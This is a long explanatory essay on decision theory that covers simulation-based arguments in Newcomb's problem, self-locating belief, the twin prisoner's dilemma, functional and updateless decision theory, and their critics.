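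A separate difficulty is that Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system is conscious because of how it works, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects this can reply that a simulation would be a "zombie", outwardly like a person but without experience, and that since she is conscious she must be the original. Neal would treat a zombie simulation like prediction by categories, and take both boxes. But an accurate zombie would go through the same steps, conclude that it was conscious, and take both boxes too. The argument from consciousness is therefore poor evidence that the chooser is real, because a zombie simulation would make the same argument and be wrong.

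### Caring about the original

A simulated chooser will never spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch her off. If she doesn't care what happens to the original, the last two columns of the table no longer matter, and EDT and CDT disagree in the usual way. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* names this as a possible point of failure. When a reader of his blog raised a related worry, Aaronson answered that the goal, by assumption, is to maximise what the real person earns.

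Neal finds it bizarre that a simulation who shares the original's thoughts and can't rule out being her would be indifferent to her, and he doubts that such indifference is even coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future. This last step is open to dispute, because people expect to become their future selves, while the simulation doesn't expect to become the original.

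Very little concern for the original is enough to favor taking one box, however. If a simulated chooser values each of the original's dollars at a fraction w of one of her own, the gain from taking one box is ½ × 1,000,000w − ½ × 1,000, which is positive whenever w is above 0.001. Neal's 2006 paper also suggests that the problem doesn't arise if the chooser had always planned to give the money to charity, because the original and the simulated chooser both want the charity to have it.

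### Dr. Evil and even odds

The chooser's credence in being the simulation can be far below one half. With these prizes, CDT favours one box if that credence exceeds 1 in 1,001. But the chooser still needs a reason to take the possibility seriously, and Adam Elga gave one in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004).

Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a fortress on the Moon, where nobody can reach him, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defence Force. The Force has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress, and the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil cares only about himself, but Elga argues that he should still surrender, because he should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. Philosophers call this uncertainty *self-locating*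 because he may know everything about what the world contains and still not know which of the two men he is. Unlike the simulated chooser, he doesn't need to care about anyone else to have a reason to surrender, since he would be tortured himself if he refused and turned out to be the duplicate.

To argue for equal credence, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Suppose first that they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga thinks that whoever wakes should still consider heads 10% likely. Now suppose that both wake however the coin lands. If one of them learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he would be in the same position as before. "Heads and Al" must therefore be one-ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate".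 The coin has no bearing on who he is, so "heads and Al" is also one-ninth as likely as "tails and Al". Given tails, then, he is equally likely to be either man.

A critic can reject the argument's starting point. Someone who already thought himself more likely to be Al would take waking up as evidence for heads. Elga himself was uneasy about the principle's consequences. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his fortress with duplicates who will suffer if they surrender, and the Force could respond by making more duplicates of its own.

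### The absent-minded driver

Credences are more controversial when the number of copies depends on chance. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails it simulates the chooser and predicts that she will choose whatever the simulation chooses, so overall it is right 75% of the time. There is one chooser on heads and two on tails, counting the simulation. "Halfers" keep a credence of ½ in heads and give ¼ to being the simulation. "Thirders" give ⅓ to each of the three positions the chooser could be in.

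With the usual prizes, both groups take one box. Suppose instead that the transparent box holds $400,000. Taking one box is still the better policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT expects to gain ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 400,000, or about $67,000, by taking one box, so she takes it. A halfer who follows CDT expects to lose $50,000 by taking one box, so she takes both.

Neal's 2006 paper defends the thirders with a story that involves no copying. A sailor with a lover in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he has one child, in whichever port a certain guidebook lists first. A child of his who hasn't seen the guidebook should reason that her birth was certain on tails but 50% likely on heads, so the probability of heads is ⅓.

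Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver (1997) shows why thirding fits the best policy. A man driving home at night must take the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and missing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = ⅔.

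At an exit he can ask whether to keep to this plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so as a thirder he gives ⅗ to being at the first and ⅖ to being at the second. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit, given that he will follow the plan at the second, and 1 at the second. Driving on is therefore worth ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6, and turning off is worth ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 1.6. Since these are equal, CDT gives him no reason to abandon the plan. A halfer would give ⅔ to being at the first exit, which makes driving on worth 5/3 and turning off worth 4/3, so he would drive on for certain.

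The match arises because raising p slightly has an effect at every exit he reaches. The total change in his prospects is the sum of those effects, weighted by how often he expects to be at each exit, and thirder credences use the same weights. If the policy is already the best available, no small change improves it, so no act can look better than the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for problems in which the agent's decisions depend on each other only through exact copies. Jessica Taylor gave a version in 2016 for memoryless environments, where an agent's act depends only on its present observation. In these environments, CDT with thirder credences also permits every policy that updateless decision theory recommends.

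The converse fails, as the trap with three simulations shows. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives an example in which both the best and the worst policies pass the test.

The same paper extends the result to predictors that don't simulate anyone. If the forecast varies smoothly with the chooser's policy, she can have credences as if the predictor ran some number of simulations, and CDT will again accept the best policy. The method can fail when the forecast changes abruptly, as it would under Nozick's own rule that the predictor leaves the box empty if the chooser randomises. Even where the method works, it may require credences that don't describe a real doubt about who the chooser is. The paper judges policies by EDT's standard and leaves the mechanism of prediction open, so the method would seem to cover Neal's statistician as well, and the chooser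 would then have to suspect that she was an entry in a church register.

### Being told which one you are

Suppose a reliable voice tells the chooser she is real. Her credence in being the simulation falls to zero, and under CDT she should take both boxes. If the simulation heard no such voice and took one box, she leaves with $1,001,000. But then the predictor has simulated the wrong situation, and its prediction is wrong. To stay accurate, it would have to play the same announcement to the simulation, even though it would be false there. Once the chooser knows this, she can't use the announcement to determine whether she is real.

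An irrelevant detail can let the chooser know whether she is simulated, just as the voice does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* mentions twins who reason identically but wear shoes of different colours. If the simulated chooser has brown shoes and the real one has black, and both know this, each knows which one she is. Their choices may match as closely as before, but the causal argument for taking one box no longer works, because it requires the chooser not to know whether she is simulated. Any reliable label would remove that uncertainty.

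### Whether a person can be copied

Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a predictor to measure a person as precisely as it likes without disturbing her, which would be possible in classical physics. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can turn one system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state into two systems in that state, so a perfect copy of a person is impossible under accepted physics.

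Nobody knows whether thought depends on such fine detail. Aaronson suggests that chaotic processes might amplify tiny fluctuations in the sodium channels of neurons until they affect a decision, perhaps within half a minute. He considers this plausible but unproven, and allows that even if it is true, a digital imitation might fool a person's closest friends for decades. Neal expects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like the chooser, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently. The surroundings matter too, since a pencil lead that breaks mid-calculation might change someone's mind. Still, an imperfect copy doesn't defeat the causal argument, because R doesn't appear in CDT's sum. It is enough that the simulated chooser shares the original's doubt about who she is and that the predictor fills the boxes according to the simulated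 chooser's choice.

Neal points out that programs on digital computers are different because engineers design those machines so that anyone can copy their state exactly. If a program deliberates in an artificial environment, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and forecast its choice perfectly. That makes the argument more practical for programs that simulate each other, or for trade that relies on simulations. Neal leaves open whether an AI should choose as a human should, and whether two identical runs create two conscious beings or one. If they create only one, there may be no fact about which of the two the chooser is, and so nothing for her to assign even odds to.

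## A prisoner's dilemma with a copy on the far side of the universe

Two runs of one program can be linked without either of them predicting the other. Suppose that an agent is a deterministic program, which means that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers copy her exactly and run the two programs in identical rooms, so far apart that light from one will never reach the other. Each must cooperate or defect, once, and each cares only about her own score. The agent's scores are:

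| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The copy faces the same table with the roles reversed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

Under CDT the agent should defect. If her credence that the copy cooperates is c, then U is 3c for cooperating and 5c + (1 − c) for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + c. A CDT agent may take one box against a simulator because she is unsure which of the two programs she is. That uncertainty makes no difference here, because defecting raises her own score whichever one she is, and cooperating helps only the other.

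However, two of the four results in the table can't happen, because the copy does whatever the agent does, even if she decides to defect at the last moment. She will score 3 or 1, never 5 or 0. A follower of CDT who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperating at 0.03, although she knows that she will score 3 if she cooperates. She can reply that 0.03 measures what cooperating would bring about if the copy's act is held fixed, and that this, rather than a forecast of her score, should guide her choice.

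The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing in *Scientific American* in 1983, called the reasoning that leads to cooperation *superrational*. He argued that if a symmetrical problem has one right answer, rational players will all find it, even if they aren't copies, so each can ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. Of the remaining outcomes, everyone prefers joint cooperation. Two followers of CDT can also know in advance that they will give the same answer, but Hofstadter's players use that expected agreement as a premise when deciding.

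### Newcomb's problem twice over

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the same four payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. For the agent, her copy's cooperation corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and her own defection to taking the extra thousand.

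Lewis thought that Newcomb's problem needs only a process whose result is a good indication of the agent's choice and isn't affected by that choice. The process can happen at any time. A copy deliberating in a distant room therefore qualifies, even though it doesn't try to predict anyone and may choose at the same moment as the agent or later.

Lewis defected for the same reason he took both boxes. Cooperating would be evidence that the copy cooperates, but it wouldn't cause the copy to cooperate. Two agents who reason like this get $1,000 each. Two-boxers usually complain that the game rewards irrationality, but that is harder to argue here because nobody set out to reward anything. They can still say that the agent is unlucky to be paired with a copy that defects.

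### How close a copy has to be

EDT gives a verdict for inexact copies too. Let q be the probability that the copy does whatever the agent does. With the scores 3, 1, 5 and 0,

V(cooperate) = 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

V(defect) = 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.714). If the choices match, the agent gains 2 by cooperating (3 instead of 1), and if they don't, she loses 5 (0 instead of 5), so the odds of a match must be better than 5 to 2. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem.

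Suppose that a rough copy follows the agent's reasoning with probability s and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The coin matches her choice half the time, so q = s + ½(1 − s), which exceeds 5/7 when s is above 3/7. EDT therefore recommends cooperating even when the copy is slightly more likely than not to be ignoring her reasoning. If the unfaithful copy always cooperates, s has to exceed ½, because defecting gains her the most against a sure cooperator. If it always defects, s only has to exceed ⅓. Most strangers probably resemble each other too little to reach these figures in a single game, although weak correlations may add up across a very large number of similar agents.

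A difference between the rooms lowers q only if it affects the decision. A red wall in one room and a blue wall in the other will seldom do so. A light signaling to the agent that her copy has already chosen is more likely to, because her copy saw no such light and many people reason differently once the other choice has been made.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to recommend cooperation here without adopting EDT. A follower of FDT treats her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks what would happen if that function returned "cooperate" wherever anyone runs or models it, and what would happen if it returned "defect" instead.

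Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, as the Mayan and Chinese calculating machines did with multiplication. A chance resemblance does not create this dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

FDT's formula closely resembles one version of CDT's. Let P be the agent's probabilities, x her observations, V the utility of the outcome and E the expected value. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, and "argmax" picks the act *a* with the highest value:

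CDT: argmax E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: argmax E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

Computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator sets one variable from outside, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT that variable is her physical act, while in FDT it is the output of the calculation she is carrying out. The quotation marks (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining) show that this is a *name* for the output in her model. She can use the name before she knows what the output is, much as a program can contain a complete description of its own code.

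A diagram of the dilemma has four nodes. The output of the shared procedure is at the top, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the copy's act. Each act then has an arrow to the agent's score. Suppose that a glitch makes the copy do the opposite 10% of the time. A follower of CDT sets the node for her own act. This has no effect on the copy's act, so the probability that the copy cooperates stays the same, and defecting looks better. A follower of FDT sets the top node, which affects both acts. If the output is "cooperate", she cooperates and her copy does so with probability 0.9, for an expected score of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it is "defect", her expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so she cooperates.

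Being confident that both will cooperate doesn't give her a reason to switch at the last moment, because the thought of switching is part of the procedure that her copy also runs. When she imagines defecting, she has to imagine the procedure returning "defect", in which case her copy probably defects too. She reasons this way without believing that any signal passes between the rooms.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. They think that imagining the agent's act changing while her copy's stays fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A follower of CDT will reply that he has imagined only one body moving differently, which is quite ordinary, and that FDT's defenders have changed the question.

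### Death in Damascus

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares argue that CDT's way of imagining alternatives fails by its own standards. They adapt a story that Gibbard and Harper used, in which Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death has already chosen a city based on a perfect prediction of what the man will do. The man can stay, or pay to flee to Aleppo.

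Fleeing wastes money, since Death will be wherever he goes. But a follower of CDT treats Death's location as fixed when he chooses, so the surer he is that he will stay, the better Aleppo looks, and the surer he is that he will flee, the better Damascus looks. On one version of CDT, he settles on roughly even odds of staying or fleeing, and calculates that he has about a 50% chance of survival in either city. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, someone then offers to sell him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Deciding by the coin would give him a 50% chance of survival. He turns it down because he calculates that he already has that chance, even though he also believes that he is certain to die without the coin.

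Gibbard and Harper attributed the instability to the man's predicament, in which whatever he chooses turns out to be wrong. Soares disagrees in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dialogue, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). He points out that the "best response" to a belief depends on which counterfactuals one uses, and that under FDT the best response is to stay. The refused coin is a serious problem for CDT, but it doesn't favour FDT over EDT, since a follower of EDT would also stay in Damascus and would buy the coin.

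### Where FDT and EDT disagree

In the diagram above, EDT gives the same figures, 2.7 and 1.4. The theories disagree when an act correlates with something that doesn't depend on the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she must then pay $1,000 for a medical check. Suppose she is almost certain she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, so under EDT she takes the $1. This makes her belief about herself true, so she never has an experience that would correct it. A follower of FDT imagines her procedure returning "take the $100", sees that this has no effect on cosmic rays, and takes the $100, as would a follower of CDT.

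FDT also permits smoking in the lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on this result and recommend that philosophers abandon the case. They point out that if everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking and the lesion would no longer be correlated.

FDT's recommendation is less clear when the predictor is Neal's statistician, who forecasts from the chooser's birthplace and schooling. Forecasting from these facts doesn't involve running her decision procedure, which suggests taking both boxes. But the statistician also uses other people's choices, and if some of those people reason as she does, part of the forecast depends on her procedure. Under FDT she therefore needs to know how much of the correlation between her choice and the forecast comes from shared reasoning, whereas under EDT she needs only the correlation.

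In FDT's formula, the observation x is part of the name of the output, so two agents who see different things are, strictly speaking, computing different outputs. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) considers a thousand identical agents who may each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't receives $1 million. Identical agents all do the same thing, so volunteering is pointless. loops believes that if each agent saw its own serial number, agents using this formula would treat the thousand choices as independent, and that nobody would volunteer.

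If that is right, numbered doors could stop two copies from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, an absurd result. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a single policy covering every possible observation. Under that version, the copies can adopt "cooperate whatever the number on the door". In the volunteer game, a thousand policies are equally good, one for each possible lone volunteer, and as loops notes, the 2017 paper doesn't specify how to break the tie.

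### Supposing that a computation came out differently

The most serious objection to FDT concerns the *do* in its formula. Mathematically, a fixed function can have only one output for a given input. If the agent's procedure returns "cooperate", then supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. FDT needs counterpossibles about the outputs of computations, which are called logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of these, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

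They nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even when its falsity may be a contradiction. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, since she doesn't yet know her own output. But a mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false is usually hoping to reach a contradiction, whereas the agent needs a stable picture of a world in which her copy defects and the rest of arithmetic is unchanged.

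The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He notes that in mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. If the agent should reason this way, then had FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities remain coherent. She presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms may entail FDT's real output, to which she now assigns probability zero.

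Schwarz also asks whether the procedure's answers to other problems would have stayed the same if it had returned a different answer in this one. Because an FDT agent supposes something about FDT in general, her choice can appear to affect people it shouldn't. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT he has children, while a follower of CDT in his position doesn't and has a better life.

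Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent who cooperates*, which is at worst false, not impossible, since such agents could exist. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops this idea, although he favours CDT. "My decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, or to whichever function the agent happens to use. On the second reading, what her algorithm returns is contingent, because she might have used a different one. Few people know their own algorithm, so Kocurek thinks that counterpossibles rarely arise for humans. They may arise for an artificial agent that can read its own source code.

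Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related solution, in which the agent imagines using a different function, and found that it doesn't remove the problem. If she imagines that *she* runs another function, she still has to say what her copy runs. A manufactured copy would run the new function too, because the engineers would have copied whatever program they started with. But if aliens arrived at the same procedure on their own, they would presumably have kept it even if evolution had given humans a different way of deciding. The contingent reading can therefore justify cooperating with an exact copy on the far side of the universe, but not with a stranger who has independently come to think the same way.

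Kocurek also argues that counterpossibles are manageable where they arise. Someone can reason about what would follow if whales were fish by using "fish" in a broader sense, without imagining an impossible animal. An agent could likewise reinterpret the terms she uses to describe her algorithm, and her probabilities would remain coherent in the language of the theorist describing her. Kocurek admits that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and that context determines which. Reinterpretation answers Schwarz's worry about coherence, but the agent still needs to know whether her copy's act changes along with her output, and she will already have assumed an answer in choosing a reinterpretation.

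Schwarz also proposes getting cooperation by changing what the agents want. An engineer could build followers of CDT who care about each other. If each player values the other's score as much as her own, the totals in the table become 6 for joint cooperation, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. That may be good engineering, but it leaves open what two selfish copies should do.

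### When two procedures count as the same

The philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019. Apart from his Bomb case, in which the agent already knows the outcome, his main objection is that there is often no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator may work out each sum and then reverse the sign, or its makers may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case both calculators do the same thing. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is correct, yet FDT's advice could depend on it.

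A defender can answer that the label doesn't matter in this example. Anyone who sees one display can work out the other, so both depend on the same sum whichever description is correct. This answer handles differences of notation, but not a partner whose reasoning only partly overlaps with the agent's. Levinstein and Soares themselves say that FDT still lacks a measure of similarity between algorithms. In the discussion around *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one contributor argues that a theory of logical counterfactuals alone would produce only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives up on defining sameness and sets logical counterfactuals aside.

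### An attempt to define the missing graph

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to define what Yudkowsky and Soares left open, starting with the operation of setting an output. In ordinary causal reasoning, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. But with logical dependence, she may already have observed something downstream of the output she is about to set. Suppose the copy is nearby instead, and a messenger reports that it has cooperated. If the agent keeps this observation, she will picture herself defecting against a cooperator and scoring 5. The post's version of FDT requires her to first "forget" everything downstream, so she pictures the copy's act changing with her own.

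Statisticians can often infer causal arrows from patterns of independence, and the post proposes finding its arrows the same way, using mathematical facts. In the twin case, an agent who is unsure what the shared procedure returns will find the two acts correlated. Once the agent learns the output, the correlation disappears, as it would if the output were a common cause. Several graphs can fit the same pattern, so the proposal relies on the hope that a rich enough set of facts will narrow them down.

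The method works only while the agent is uncertain about the output and the two acts. Once she knows them, each has probability 1 and no correlation is left to analyse, so she would have to reason from an earlier state of mind. The post suggests two possible solutions. She could use the early probabilities of a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. Or she could treat two facts as connected when a proof of one would help in writing a proof of the other, which needs no artificial ignorance. The post's final recipe still relies on intuition to draw the graph.

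The post also describes a conflict with thirder credences, which fit well with CDT. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier waking. A thirder considers tails twice as likely as heads. If she also treats her decision about a bet as settling what she does at both wakings, she counts the payoff on tails twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1 on a fair coin. EDT has the same problem. The author regards the thirder's adjustment as philosophically suspicious and proposes dropping it. The author still prefers this approach to physical CDT, partly because of the twin dilemma. A follower of CDT could commit in advance to cooperating with future copies, but the author doesn't think such a commitment is the real reason to cooperate.

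### Whether logical counterfactuals exist

Jessica Taylor doubts that there is anything to define. Writing as jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, she considers statements about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A *computational logical counterfactual* supposes that a particular machine, given a particular input, behaves differently from how it actually does. She assumes a consistent mathematical theory, such as ordinary arithmetic, that can prove every true statement that a given machine halts with a given output.

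These assumptions already cause trouble for FDT. If the agent's procedure halts and returns "cooperate", one can prove in arithmetic that it does. Supposing that it returns "defect" then produces a contradiction, from which one can prove both that the copy defects and that it cooperates. Avoiding this requires deciding which parts of arithmetic to suspend, and the machine's code doesn't specify which. Taylor argues that the problem is at the very least philosophical as well as difficult. She goes further and concludes that the question is not well posed, that computational logical counterfactuals don't exist, and that FDT, which needs them, is therefore ill-defined.

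Defenders of FDT can reply that CDT has the same problem. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, notes that when a deterministic robot chooses one delivery route, its taking the other is also logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that any principled objection to controlling a function's output applies equally to controlling a deterministic body. The comparison is not quite fair, because a physical fault can change what a machine does but not what a mathematical function returns. For example, a stray particle could flip a bit in the robot's memory and send it down the other road. A follower of CDT can describe the alternative act as a small fault of this kind.

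Taylor's argument applies only to FDT as the 2017 paper defines it, and she exempts what she calls logical EDT. Such an agent is uncertain what its output will be and conditions on each possibility instead of intervening on the output. This is enough for it to cooperate with its copy. But once it has proved what it will do, it can no longer condition on the alternatives, and it again faces the problem of the agent who takes $1 for fear of cosmic rays. If Taylor is right, there is still an evidential argument for cooperating, but FDT loses the device that was supposed to distinguish shared reasoning from coincidence.

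### Learning that similar agents act alike

An agent might also discover the link from experience, without a theory of logical counterfactuals. In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a mathematical framework for agents that learn alongside other learners. Standard models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, place the agent outside the world it predicts. In the new framework, the agent also predicts its own future actions, so it starts out uncertain about itself. If it considers the hypothesis that another agent runs a similar algorithm, its own action becomes evidence about what the other will do. The paper shows that such agents can cooperate in ways that agents who treat their own choices as separate from the world cannot.

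For example, suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.1 to its partner running the same program and 0.9 to its partner tossing coins. Each time their moves match, the odds in favour of the same program double. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after three matches they are 8 to 9. This is a credence of about 0.47, which is above the 3/7 (about 0.43) at which EDT recommends cooperating.

The agent in the sealed room can't collect evidence of this kind about her distant copy, since no result will ever reach her. She would have to observe similar agents nearby and assume the pattern holds across the universe.

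## Counterfactual mugging and other cases where the agent already knows the outcome

In the cases so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor or her distant copy has done. In other cases she already knows, and there CDT and EDT agree with each other but disagree with FDT.

Vladimir Nesov described the best-known of these cases in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells a woman that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of this game, and she will never meet Omega again.

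| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuses when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100. Under CDT she should refuse, because paying has no good effects. Under EDT she should also refuse, because although paying may be evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, she already knows the coin landed tails. But LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of both theories would agree to the deal if offered it before the toss. Economists call it *dynamic inconsistency* when an agent makes a plan and later rejects it, although her goals haven't changed.

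Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts payers and refusers correctly with probability r, the expected value in advance is 5,000r − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − r) for refusing, so paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

Nesov rules out two easy reasons for paying. The woman learns of the game too late to sign a contract forfeiting $1,000 if she refuses, which would have led even a follower of CDT to pay. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe. She therefore can't justify giving up $100 as a way to get $10,000 for a real counterpart in another branch.

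One of Nesov's readers argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells her that it would have given her $10,000, but it worked out that she would have refused to pay $100 on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another reader objected that she isn't facing two equally likely results, because the coin has already landed.

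A third offered a more familiar version. A sales team has two lottery tickets left, one of them worth $10,000, and calls a woman while she is out. Her friend Bob buys one of the tickets for her for $100, it loses, and he asks her for the $100. Those who answered thought that she should repay him. But she has a friendship with Bob to protect, and nothing suggests that he would have kept the winnings from the other ticket if he had expected her to refuse to pay for a losing one.

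A follower of CDT might pay if Omega makes its forecast by simulation. On heads, Omega would simulate her being asked for the money, and on tails it would ask the real woman. When she hears the request, she should think it equally likely that she is real or simulated. Paying costs her $100 if she is real and earns the real woman $10,000 if she is simulated, so its expected value is ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100, which is $4,950 again. However, Omega would have to tell the simulated woman falsely that the coin had landed tails. If Omega is honest even with simulations, or forecasts without running any, she knows that she is real, and under CDT she should again refuse.

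### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior credences, the ones she had before making her observations.

Dai calls an AI's decision algorithm S. It receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S at one or more points. For each possible output, S works out how the world-program would run if S returned that output for the input it received, then picks the output that leads to the best results. If S doesn't know which program the world is, it weighs the candidates by their prior probabilities and doesn't discard any because of what it has observed.

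Suppose the AI has $100 when Omega arrives and Omega predicts accurately. If S pays when asked, the AI ends up with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the AI has $100 either way. S therefore pays, even after learning how the coin landed.

An updateless agent still learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an AI draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and its answers are scored by a logarithmic rule. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so the AI says ½ at first and 4/9 after drawing a red ball. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same answers. The AI can judge this policy best before the first draw, but the answers the policy gives depend on which balls have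 been drawn.

This also answers an objection in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that if her choice is judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Abram Demski, a UDT researcher, replied in the comments on the essay that the best policy according to her prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like.

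### Why the later version chooses whole policies

Dai's first version of UDT chose the best output for the one input it had received. He later found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and she gets nothing whichever she chooses. If it implies that copy 2 chooses the opposite, A and B are equally good, so she may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A.

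The revised version, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and only then looks up what it prescribes for her input. The numbered copies have four policies to choose from. Two of them make the copies choose alike, and two make them choose differently. If both copies search the list in the same order, they settle on the same one, such as "1 takes A and 2 takes B", and each collects $10.

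### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a woman dying in the desert. He will take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she intends to. Once she is in the city, she should keep the money according to both CDT and EDT. If she knows in the desert that she will keep it, she can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. If dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, she loses $10,990 on average with a policy of paying, compared with $990,000 with a policy of refusing.

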